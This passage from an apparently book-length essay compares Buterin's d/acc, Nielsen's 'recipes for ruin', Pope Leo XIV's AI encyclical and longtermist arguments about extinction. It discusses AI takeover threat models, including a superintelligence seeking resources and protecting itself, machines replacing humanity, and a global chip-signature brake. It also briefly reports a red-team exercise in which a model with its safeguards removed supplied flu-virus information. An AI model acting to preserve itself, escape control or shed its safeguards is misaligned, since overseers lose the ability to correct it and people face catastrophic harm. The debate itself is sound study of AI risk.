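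### Dangers behind, several paths ahead

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) in response to Andreessen's manifesto, published a month earlier, and agreed with much of it. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century. In poor and rich countries alike, the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are much larger than the dips from the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. If progress does this much good, even a ten-year delay means many more deaths. He thinks drug regulators overlook this because they notice the twenty people a failed trial kills and not the 200,000 who die waiting for a treatment.

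Buterin compares three pictures of where humanity stands. Opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. In his own picture, the dangers are behind us, as the accelerationists say, but only some of the paths ahead are good, so it is unsafe either to stop or to accelerate without considering the direction.

Buterin doesn't rely on profit to set the direction of technology. New technology often solves problems that older technology caused, but he insists that this takes deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because people spent decades worrying about the climate, and governments and companies paid for the research. He credits such coordinated action rather than Andreessen's "techno-capital machine", and so directly rejects the control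 claim.

All of these problems left people time to react, though. London had choked on coal smoke for generations before it cleaned up its air.

Buterin thinks people may not get a second chance if AI goes wrong. He sees AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours, so its arrival would be more like humans outstripping monkeys than like the invention of the printing press. A superintelligent machine with almost any goal would seek resources and protect itself, and humans use those resources and could threaten its safety. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average.

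Buterin wants more for humanity than survival. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would like to live in, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels. But the machines make all the important decisions in those books, and he thinks the humans are little more than pets. He also worries about human dictators, because AI surveillance and robot armies would remove two limits on their power. Emperors could never watch everyone, and they needed soldiers who might refuse an order.

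This makes him suspicious of plans to save the world by giving a small group control over AI. He ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer that one organisation monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or that AI be delayed by ten years for everyone, and delay won all nine. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency developer online tend to dislike central control, so the polls are weak evidence of what everybody else thinks.

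### Mountains, vaccines and scam filters

Buterin bases d/acc on the balance between attack and defence. Switzerland can leave a lot of power with its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. On the Eurasian steppe, where nothing stopped an army on horseback, people needed a strong ruler to protect them. Buterin wants technology to make people everywhere easier to defend, as mountains did for the Swiss, so that they depend less on strong rulers for protection.

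Good defences also spare people from arguing about whom to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, nobody has to hunt down the people who spread the disease. Buterin learned that groups handle such arguments badly from Gitcoin Grants, where many small donors decide how to divide a larger fund. After some donors objected to money going to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many people hated the idea.

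Buterin describes four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes anti-missile systems and sturdy infrastructure, which he thinks people underrate. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so equipment that lets a town feed and power itself could save more people than a missile shield. Biological defence covers clean indoor air, early detection, tests and vaccines.

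Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as a thief emptying somebody's account. Buterin's examples include web browsers that wall off each application from the rest of the computer, and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A voter could use one to prove that she is a citizen who hasn't voted yet without showing which citizen she is.

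With information, people often disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, the Twitter system that adds a correction to a post only when users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. He admits that calling all such tools "defence" is a bit of a stretch, since some mostly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

The categories of defensive and offensive technology also overlap. Nielsen observes that most technologies have both uses, and that many countries with nuclear weapons call them defensive. The satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected, one of Buterin's examples, can also help an army direct an assault. Buterin replies that "freedom" has blurry edges as well and is still worth defending. That reply is adequate for air filters but less helpful for AI, where the same model may find a security hole for someone who wants to fix it and for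 someone who wants to exploit it.

### What a cheap air filter does to an attacker

In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay, Buterin (2025) imagines a new virus in 2042. Within a day of scientists sequencing it, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak is over in two months, without lockdowns.

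The story gives no figure for how fast the virus spreads, but made-up numbers show why the price of a defence matters. Suppose an attacker infects a hundred people with a virus that each of them passes to three others. The 60% who follow the advice pass on two-thirds fewer infections, which cuts the overall spread by 40%. Filters halve the spread in any building that has them. Only a fifth of buildings have filters while they are expensive, but all buildings get them once they are cheap.

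| Defences | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Masks and tests, filters in a fifth of buildings | 1.62 | 12,400 |
| Masks and tests, filters in every building | 0.9 | 35 |

In the second row the outbreak is smaller but still growing. In the third it dies out after about a thousand cases, because each infection leads to fewer than one more on average. (This is the feedback sum from earlier, with *g* at 0.9.) The attacker's virus hasn't changed, but cheaper filters have reduced a catastrophe to a short outbreak in one city. This defense also works without anyone catching the attacker, which matters because a person who releases a virus can be very hard to trace.

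The attacker can respond by looking for a more contagious virus. These defences stop 70% of transmission, so a virus that would otherwise infect more than about 3.3 people per case can still cause a growing outbreak. In a population without immunity, each measles case infects around fifteen people.

### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, liked d/acc but thought it might fail for roughly this reason. In notes published two days after the essay appeared, he asks about what he calls recipes for ruin, which are simple, cheap instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but only a good start if some do.

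Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, sharpens the worry by suggesting that some recipes may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have built. His example is self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection against such a recipe may be not to discover it.

He admits he can't show that such recipes exist. His case rests on how badly people have guessed before. Two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, can destroy a city if someone brings them together in the right way. This would have sounded absurd to anyone who didn't know modern physics, and Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. The physicists who made the bomb possible were trying to understand atoms, not choosing between attack and defence,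 so a d/acc funder in 1910 would have had no reason to turn them down.

Research on defence can also arm attackers. Nielsen recalls the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US army biodefence researcher who had helped investigate the attacks.

According to Nielsen, physicists and chemists tend to find dominant recipes plausible and economists tend not to, and he suspects that each group is drawing on its training. That seems right, since the evidence is thin. But a supporter of d/acc still has reason to worry, because a single such recipe would be enough for catastrophe, and AI that speeds up science would also speed up the search for one.

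Nielsen's other objection, which doesn't depend on speculation, is that markets supply safety well when a danger is obvious to the customer, but much less well when the harm is slow or falls on somebody else. After the crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, buyers stayed away and rival companies learned to build safer planes. Early refrigerators, on the other hand, leaked ammonia, which killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were safe in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer.

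The filters in the table have this problem. A landlord who installs them pays the whole bill, while much of the benefit goes to people his tenants would otherwise have infected. If left to the market, filters could well stay in only one building out of five. Nielsen therefore wanted to know exactly how Buterin would change the market, which Buterin had hardly explained in the first essay.

### Who pays, and who is liable

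The 2025 essay answers part of this. Buterin wants better ways to fund public goods, projects that help huge numbers of people but can't easily charge them. People judge large quantities badly. In a well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds and about the same to save 200,000. Under Buterin's scheme, "deep funding", jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. AI models compete to make the comparisons the jurors had no time for, and the scheme distributes money according to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

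This is a clever way to divide money, but it still needs donors, and much of the money has come through luck. In 2021 Buterin received a large windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, which paid for two organisations. CryptoRelief began with India's covid emergency and moved on to medical research there. Balvi funds open-source work on airborne disease, including germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap air-quality tests, vaccines and a system that searches public data for early signs of epidemics.

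By January 2025, Buterin could report progress on vaccines whose design anyone can check, and governments had begun to use zero-knowledge proofs in identity documents. The movement had held its first large event in November 2024, a day of talks at an Ethereum conference where Buterin gave a ten-minute introduction, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). He conceded, however, that private companies still owned the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about, including vaccines.

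His second answer is liability, the rule that whoever causes damage can be sued for it. He would start with the people who use an AI system, because they decide what it does and, if liable, would demand systems that follow instructions closely. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also make the companies that build and run the systems liable. His most original suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of hacked equipment. If a rogue AI took over a water company's pumps, the company would have to pay part of the damages, which gives it a reason to secure the pumps beforehand.

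Liability can make the landlord and the water company think about other people's safety. But it does nothing about armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and it can't deter anyone from causing a catastrophe so severe that no courts remain to hear a lawsuit.

### A brake for the whole world

The criticism that impressed Buterin most came from AI safety researchers. They argued that defences may take decades to build, while superintelligence could be about six years away, so speeding up good technology isn't enough and somebody has to slow down the dangerous kind. He admitted that his first essay had no plan for this.

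If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, each provide a signature every week. The signatures would authorize every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Laptops and phones would work as normal.

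Buterin thinks even a pause of a year or two could matter, because a year in which people treat the danger like a war could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. He calls the plan a stopgap, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. So the pause is only worth having if people use it to build the defences.

It also fits poorly with the rest of d/acc, because three organisations that can switch off nearly all of the world's AI hardware hold the sort of central power Buterin distrusts. The all-or-nothing design stops them from favouring their friends, but any one of the three could withhold its signature to get something it wanted, and the threat would grow as more hospitals and businesses came to depend on AI. These drawbacks may be acceptable in exchange for a brake.

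When US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, Buterin said he would still rather build the emergency control than slow AI down immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* (2025).

### How much of Land is left

Buterin accepts the feedback claim and takes its runaway version seriously. On a podcast run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained how faster-than-exponential growth would increase a leading company's advantage. If one AI company is always a year ahead of another and capabilities double every year, the leader is always twice as capable. But if capabilities double in the first year, quadruple in the next and then grow eightfold, the same one-year lead makes the leader twice, then four times, then eight times as capable. Such growth would therefore defeat the decentralised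 part of d/acc, however many companies there were at the start.

Buterin partly rejects the control claim. He thinks people can steer technological progress and slow it for a while, but can't stop it, because in any world short of a dictatorship somebody will cheat and get ahead. Bans on nuclear weapons have worked so far, he says, but such strategies "cannot work forever". He treats the replacement claim as a serious danger rather than a forecast, and he endorses acceleration only in directions that leave people in charge.

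By 2026 Buterin was arguing more with people who worry about AI as much as he does than with e/acc. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that employees who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and explain why in public. Alexander prefers a "Plan C", in which the more careful companies race ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same as the nationalist case for winning the race, since both assume that "we are the good guys".

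Buterin also argues that if several companies follow Plan C, each will see the others as the threat it has to beat, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He would rather combine international oversight and cryptographic checks with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that defenders everywhere have good tools.

Attackers can download open models too. Nielsen describes an exercise in which participants posed as people trying to obtain the 1918 flu virus. An open model from Meta usually refused to help, but a version with its safeguards removed gave some of them nearly all the key information. They might have found it elsewhere, and Nielsen doubts that keeping models closed would help for long, because the know-how spreads anyway. Still, open models help defence only if defenders can act on what they learn faster than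 attackers can. That may be true of software, since one repair can go out to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can update human immune systems that way.

### Merging with the machines

Buterin is only partly a "post-accelerationist", because he keeps much of transhumanism. He doubts that people could keep giving orders to machines far smarter than themselves. He compares such a machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and who could surely talk the child into signing a release. He thinks people will have to become part of the superintelligence to avoid becoming pets.

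The plan would begin with software that lets an artist and an AI revise a drawing together, instead of leaving everything to the AI after one instruction. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's nervous system directly to a machine, would come next. Eventually people might upload their minds. Buterin calls this the ultimate form of physical defence, since keeping backups would then protect a person. He repeated the plan in 2025 and described its goal as a "tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

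Buterin's own reasoning makes it hard to believe that merging with machines would keep humans in control. He says that in any competition, civilisations that insist on human control will lose to those that let machines decide. A merged mind should lose to a pure machine for the same reason, because its human half slows it down. Uploading might speed up the human half, but after enough upgrades it is unclear how much of the person would remain to exercise control.

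Nielsen objects for a different reason. He thinks merging wouldn't make anyone safe, because the danger comes from how much power intelligence confers, and a person with an enhanced brain could follow a recipe for ruin as easily as a machine could. He also expects that whoever makes the implants would have great power over the people who wear them. Open-source designs, which Buterin favours, would do little to change this, because very few people can rewrite even their own web browser. Nielsen isn't against a posthuman future, and hopes for many kinds of new minds living together.

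### Clean air now, backups later

A strength of d/acc is that it gives people something worthwhile to do. Buterin complains that AI safety campaigners mostly tell developers to stop, while e/acc tells them they are already heroes. He tells them to build, but to choose carefully what they build. An engineer who makes a cheaper air filter has done some good even if the control claim is true and nobody ever steers AI. Buterin offers less to people who don't build technology. Nielsen remarks that technology is something done to most people, however much they benefit from it.

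D/acc is also better than Tivy's ambition at looking after people who can't protect themselves. Filtered air protects a man with dementia without his having to do anything, and Buterin's 2042 story pays particular attention to somebody with an immune condition. But Buterin models harm as an attack, and the translator lost work because her agencies found something cheaper, not because anyone attacked her. Like Hui, he would want better software for her, but d/acc gives the agencies no reason to buy it. Nielsen also noticed this gap and asked what d/acc has to do with inequality.

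Only part of the proposal passes the third test, staying in the shared present. A school that installs filters this autumn should have fewer sick children by spring, and that is worth doing for those children. Uploading fails the test outright. Others can adopt the filters without accepting uploading, but Buterin can't drop uploading so easily, because it is his only lasting answer to how people avoid becoming pets.

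## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI: accepting the technology, denying its inevitability

In *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), his 2026 encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV accepts that the technology is changing history but insists that people choose where the change leads. Buterin thinks people will have to merge with machines to avoid becoming their pets, but Leo wants them to remain human, limits included.

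### What an encyclical is

An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. It is among the most authoritative documents a pope writes, and Catholics are supposed to accept what it teaches about faith and morals. But popes don't normally use encyclicals to make infallible pronouncements, and Catholics have more room to disagree about practical matters, such as whether a particular law would work. Encyclicals don't bind non-Catholics. Hatch (2026) points out in *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo’s Magnifica Humanitas* that a pope's first encyclical attracts special attention because it often sets the tone for his reign.

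Leo XIV signed his encyclical on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter about factory workers. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also defended workers' associations and argued that a man who accepts a wage too low to live on, because no employer offers better, is a victim of injustice. Leo XIV chose his name partly because he saw AI as another industrial revolution.

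Pope Leo XIV's encyclical has five chapters and 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). In *RTMH* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a "weird document" because much of it isn't about AI.

### The tower and the city

Leo frames the letter with two images of building: the Tower of Babel and a city that people build together and share. In the Babel story, told in Genesis 11, people who all speak one language set out to build a tower to heaven and make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech, and they scatter.

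The builders of Babel cooperate very well, so Leo can't be recommending teamwork alone. The contrast is clearer in the biblical Book of Nehemiah, which describes how the Israelites rebuilt Jerusalem. The Immanent Frame, a site about religion and public life, uses the story to illustrate its essay on the encyclical. Goldsmiths, perfume-makers and one official's daughters each repair a stretch of the city wall, many of them opposite their own houses. Nehemiah cares about the wall, but when poor families among the builders complain that creditors have taken their fields, he stops to make the creditors return them.

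Leo says that technology is not an enemy of humanity, but he also denies that it is neutral. According to Angelus News, a Catholic publication, he means that designers build their own moral choices into their tools. For example, if an agency's software ranks translators by words per hour, its designer has put speed ahead of accuracy, and even a kind manager who uses it will reward speed. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist's reply, quotes with approval a passage in which Leo writes that using AI is "never a purely technical matter".

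Leo also writes that today's AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework in which the intelligence grows rather than design every detail. If so, an AI system may also behave in ways that none of its designers chose. That makes it even less neutral, but also makes it harder to hold the designers responsible for everything it does, or to assume that better intentions would fix it.

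### A habit of thought with owners

The chapter on AI starts from what Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, called the technocratic paradigm. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* quotes the definition as letting "the logic of efficiency, control and profit alone" shape decisions. In his encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), Francis argued that people find it hard to use powerful technology without adopting its logic. A hospital might buy scheduling software to give its nurses more time with patients, then start judging the nurses by patients per hour because the software can count that.

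This resembles Land's claim that means of production turn into ends, but Land attributed it to capital itself, while the popes attribute it to a habit of thought and to the people who profit from it. People can break habits and pass laws against profiteers, so Leo can accept much of Land's description without accepting that nobody is in control. Bazela (2026), in *From Rerum Novarum to Magnifica Humanitas*, reads the encyclical as a warning against technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt.

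Leo then turns to digital power, which comes from controlling data and the systems that process it. When an algorithm helps decide who gets a loan or a job, its owner gains influence over people who may not know the algorithm exists. UnHerd's *Pope Leo’s encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) finds Leo XIV too polite about these owners. Leo XIII had attacked a "small number of very rich men", and Pius XI wrote in 1931 of a "despotic economic dictatorship".

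Explaining how people can choose is harder than saying that they can. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said at the launch that every leading AI lab, including his own, is under commercial and geopolitical pressure, as well as "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition" (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*). He thinks these pressures will always influence people in the labs, however sincere they are. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from Tivy's case, and appeals to conscience don't solve it. The companies need a rule that applies to all of them, or some reason to trust each other.

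The history of Catholic social teaching suggests that such rules are possible. In 1951 West Germany gave workers as many seats as shareholders on the supervisory boards of large coal and steel companies. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was a Catholic whose party drew on the tradition that *Rerum Novarum* began. The unions' threat to strike probably influenced the law more than papal teaching did. But the law shows that people could change who had power over an industrial process without controlling all of it, and Leo's position requires only that this be possible.

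### What "disarming" AI would involve

Leo calls on people to "disarm" AI. Four days after his election in 2025, he had asked journalists to disarm communication by ridding it of prejudice and hatred, so he doesn't mean only weapons.

Weapons are the clearest case, though, and they mainly concern states. Leo opposes letting AI make decisions to kill, and he wants governments to regulate the technology. Unlike a commander who orders an attack, a targeting program can't refuse to carry on, feel remorse or stand trial.

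For companies, disarming AI would mean giving up some of the advantages it provides over workers, customers and rivals. The agency could stop using its software to push down the translator's rate, for example. This costs money, and a company that disarms alone may lose business to one that doesn't, so regulation matters here too. Users have less power, but a manager can still read job applications herself, and anyone can decide not to fake a neighbour's voice.

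### Transhumanism as a story about salvation

Leo treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie much of the technology. By posthumanism he means a looser group of ideas that question whether humanity should keep its special place, or even continue. In paragraphs 116 and 118 he cites the Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (March 2026), a study by Catholic theologians. Aleteia's *Vatican warns against tech superhuman myth* (2026) reports that the theologians criticise both movements and propose a renewed Christian account of what a human being is.

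The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said at the launch that earlier encyclicals had warned people not to expect salvation from the market, the nation-state or the forces of history. Leo adds AI to the list. She said that ideologies that treat total autonomy and overcoming human limits as "saving" goals create new kinds of dependence and exclusion. For instance, someone who uploaded her mind to escape her body would depend completely on whoever ran the computer.

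Leo responds to the idea of replacing humanity mostly with a list of people, which Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández (2026) went through at the launch. In paragraph 124, Leo names women who "have helped to make history more human", including Marie Curie, the Catholic activist Dorothy Day and Benazir Bhutto, the Muslim prime minister of Pakistan. In paragraph 125, he adds martyrs such as Maximilian Kolbe, the friar who took another prisoner's place in a starvation cell at Auschwitz, and "martyrs of everyday life", including parents, nurses and volunteers. He concludes in paragraph 126 that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed".

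This is incomplete as an argument, because a successionist could list just as many human atrocities. But it counters Land's claim that self-improving intelligence is the only real purpose. People don't admire Kolbe for his intelligence. If what he did was worth doing, then intelligence isn't the only thing that matters, and a more intelligent successor wouldn't necessarily be better.

### Why limits might be good

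Leo's most distinctive claim is that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". In a passage quoted in National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, he reasons that experiencing vulnerability, suffering and failure helps people recognise the dignity of every person, including themselves. Rowlands says that people learn compassion and generosity partly through their limits.

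Leo says in paragraph 118 that "it is right to strive to alleviate the suffering that marks human life", so he doesn't have to accept that smallpox was justified because it taught people compassion. But it is hard to see where relieving suffering stops and overcoming limits begins. A cataract operation relieves suffering. So would a drug that prevented dementia, or one that slowed ageing in general, which is roughly what many transhumanists want. A researcher on ageing couldn't use Leo's principle to decide when to stop.

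It works better as a warning about attitudes. A society that sees dependence as a defect to engineer away will tend to look down on people who are still dependent, and there will always be some. If agency gives a life its worth, then the life of the man with dementia in Tivy's case loses worth every month, whereas for Leo it loses none. Leo's view leaves room for a cure for dementia but requires treating the man as fully human in the meantime.

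Leo locates meaning in relationships and in what people give one another. The theologians' study calls personal identity "a gift and a task" and has a section on being a gift to others. People receive their lives, bodies and first language without earning them, mostly from people who looked after them for years without pay, and they find meaning in giving something in turn. As the Immanent Frame essay puts it, "you cannot optimize your way to love." A grieving friend needs a letter from somebody she knows, and a machine would not meet that need even if it wrote a better one.

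### What Leo leaves out

Leo doesn't discuss whether AI could cause human extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls this omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document on AI risk. He also finds Leo's case for humanity superficial, but says he would forgive that for the sake of an alliance against reckless accelerationists. Leo doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence either. He writes that AI may "often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity", but that it lacks the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people become wise.

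Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* points out that *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, went further than the encyclical by discussing both general intelligence and catastrophic risk. A commenter on the copy of *RTMH* on the forum LessWrong suggests that the encyclical is silent because a machine takeover would be hard to reconcile with the Second Coming of Christ. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same Church published *Antiqua et Nova*.

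Leo says that humanity must not be replaced, which answers people who want it to be. But Tivy and Häggström worry that machines could replace people even though hardly anyone wants it, because the machines' makers lose control of them. Leo asks for human control over particular decisions, such as whether to fire a missile, but says much less about how people would keep control of a system more capable than they are. His remark that AI systems are grown, and not designed in every detail, could have led him to that question.

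The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praises the letter for avoiding both "apocalyptic doomerism" and utopian talk, and Giraud (2026), in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism*, also places it outside the usual camps. But Leo could have discussed extinction without becoming apocalyptic. He mentions nuclear war without being accused of treating it as the whole meaning of the present.

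Leo's case doesn't depend on the feedback claim, so bad forecasts wouldn't undermine it. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, his questions about hiring, weapons and the worth of dependent people would still apply to the technology people already have. For the same reason, he has little to tell someone who accepts that choices are possible but thinks only a few years remain to make them. Francis was more direct in 2015, when he wrote that people need to slow down.

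### Who welcomed it, and who didn't

Olah, a self-declared atheist according to Fortune (2026), welcomed the letter and asked for more critics whom the industry's incentives "cannot bend". He gave the Church three questions to work on. If AI displaces workers on a very large scale, how can the gains reach poor countries, when a handful of rich countries develop the technology and no mechanism exists for sharing the gains? What would it look like for families to flourish alongside AI? And what are these systems? Olah said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he doesn't know what this means. The finding doesn't refute Leo, because a state can work like grief without anyone feeling it, but Olah treats the question of whether these systems feel anything as open, while Leo sounds fairly settled on it.

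Olah also said that Anthropic had found a conviction among leaders of many faiths and cultures that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". The "if" clause shifts attention to how to make AI go well and away from whether to build it, a question that a pope who denies inevitability might have wanted to keep open.

*Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over limits on military uses of AI, and that a link with another powerful institution could help the company's standing. In the same report, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complained that Leo relied too much on the usual talking points of academics and campaigners. By August, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed the encyclical, according to *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI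 encyclical* (McLellan, 2026). Transformer's critic suspects that it is too easy to endorse, and suggests that the head of an AI lab might rather hear about data sovereignty and water consumption than about superintelligence.

Some of the sharpest disagreement was religious. An essay in the National Catholic Reporter contrasts Leo with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit palaeontologist who thought that evolution was moving towards greater complexity and consciousness, with Christ at work inside it. Teilhard wanted technology to deepen humanity's shared mind, not to help individuals escape their bodies. According to the essay, Leo sees Babel in the next stage of evolution, while Teilhard would see the continuing birth of Christ. Teilhard's view is more hopeful than Leo's, but it shares a weakness with Land's. If grace is already at work in the process, it is harder to say that a particular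 machine is a mistake.

### Whether it needs God

Angelus News sums up the encyclical as "God is God and we are not Him," which may leave readers who don't believe in God wondering what it offers them. In *Magnifica humanitas*, a discussion on the Buddhist forum SuttaCentral, a monk writing his own response objects to Leo's emphasis on belief in Christ and says it would be "unthinkable" for him to begin a work that way. Another member replies that an encyclical is formally addressed to bishops, and through them to Catholics, so Leo was reminding his readers of what they already share.

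Much of the argument doesn't depend on belief in God. Anyone can check whether illness tends to make people more sympathetic, though it clearly makes some of them bitter. Atheists also received their lives and first languages from other people without earning them. The claim that every person has the same worth, whatever they can do, is harder to establish. Leo bases it on God having made and loved each person, while secular defenders of human rights usually assume it. Neither approach will persuade someone who denies the claim, but plenty of people accept it without the theology, and Leo's list of admirable people includes Curie, who had lost her faith.

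The encyclical's argument for accepting death does depend on belief in God. Leo believes that death isn't the end, so he can ask people to accept that they will die. A transhumanist could fairly say that Leo also expects to overcome mortality and only disagrees about the method. An atheist who follows his advice gives up more than he does. She may still decide that a life with an end is worth having, but not because the encyclical promises something beyond it.

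### The nurse, the translator and heaven

Leo easily passes the test of giving people something to do, because a nurse who sits up with a dying patient has done something worthwhile even if nobody ever steers AI. Unlike Tivy or Buterin, he also offers something to people with no special talent or ambition.

Leo XIV is strongest on care for others. He would tell the translator that her worth never depended on her rate, which is kind but doesn't help her pay the rent. The tradition he writes in goes further. By Leo XIII's reasoning, if she accepts a third of her old pay only because no agency offers more, and she can't live on it, the agency is wronging her. None of the other positions is as clear that somebody owes her something. There is a danger in praising carers as everyday martyrs, however, because admiration costs less than practical help and can take its place. The daughter who works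 nights and looks after her father by day might prefer a paid evening off.

Leo's examples suggest that a religion can hope for heaven and still pass the test of staying in the shared present, though the two seem hard to reconcile. Tricycle's story of the abbot and the statue has plenty of Christian equivalents, and preachers have often told the poor to wait for their reward. But Kolbe, one of Leo's examples, acted on his belief in heaven by volunteering to die in another prisoner's place.

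## The dispute with existential-risk researchers

Leo's encyclical doesn't discuss whether AI could kill everyone, which is the main concern of researchers who study existential risk. They can fairly ask people who accept acceleration why anyone would work to make the process safer if it will continue whatever people do.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), is the best-known argument for putting safety first, but it begins with a case for speed. Stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. Bostrom estimates that there are about ten trillion (10¹³) stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling the region would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could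 live as simulations on computers built around the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, should care more about preventing extinction than about hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving a few decades late wastes almost none of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the probability that anyone reaches it by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or ten million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

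This argument works only if people who may never be born count as much as people who already exist. Bostrom recognizes this, and in the same paper considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone with this view wants living people to survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of technology, so she has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that they die of old age first, and the second risk gives her a reason to speed up development.

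### An asteroid leaves nobody behind

Matthew Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument fits asteroids much better than AI. A large enough asteroid might leave a planet on which intelligent life never evolves again. An AI that killed everyone would presumably keep running, and could build its own civilisation and settle the galaxy. Barnett (2026) calls this a catastrophe of replacement in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay posted in January on a forum for effective altruists. He says it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the enormous future would still happen, with machines living in it.

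If that is right, the 10²³ future lives no longer settle the matter, and the deaths that faster medical progress could prevent become important. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

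Barnett doesn't want humanity replaced, so he isn't a successionist. But his argument depends on the premise that the machines' future would be worth roughly as much as ours, and the replies under his essay mostly attack that premise.

Toby Tremlett pointed out that the machines might not survive either. If somebody used AI to design a disease that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too, an outcome much like that of the asteroid. Dylan Richardson argued that surviving machines might not have minds like ours. They might have only brief flashes of experience, or mostly painful experience, and never build anything we would call a civilisation.

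*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) already answers one possible response, that a more intelligent machine would also be wiser and would make something good of the universe. According to the paper, this response depends on three assumptions: that there are moral truths to discover, that those truths would be good for humans if machines applied them, and that the machines would act on them. Human sociopaths, for example, often know what morality requires without acting on it. Even a sincerely moral machine might decide that humans produce well-being inefficiently and replace them with something more efficient.

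David Denkenberger objected that when the numbers are this large, Barnett's argument works only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, because even a difference of one part in a billion would be astronomical. Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually anyway, so preventing a takeover now would only delay that loss by a very short time by cosmic standards. Denkenberger replied that even if the eventual loss of control is 99% likely, the remaining 1% chance of keeping control is enough for his objection to hold.

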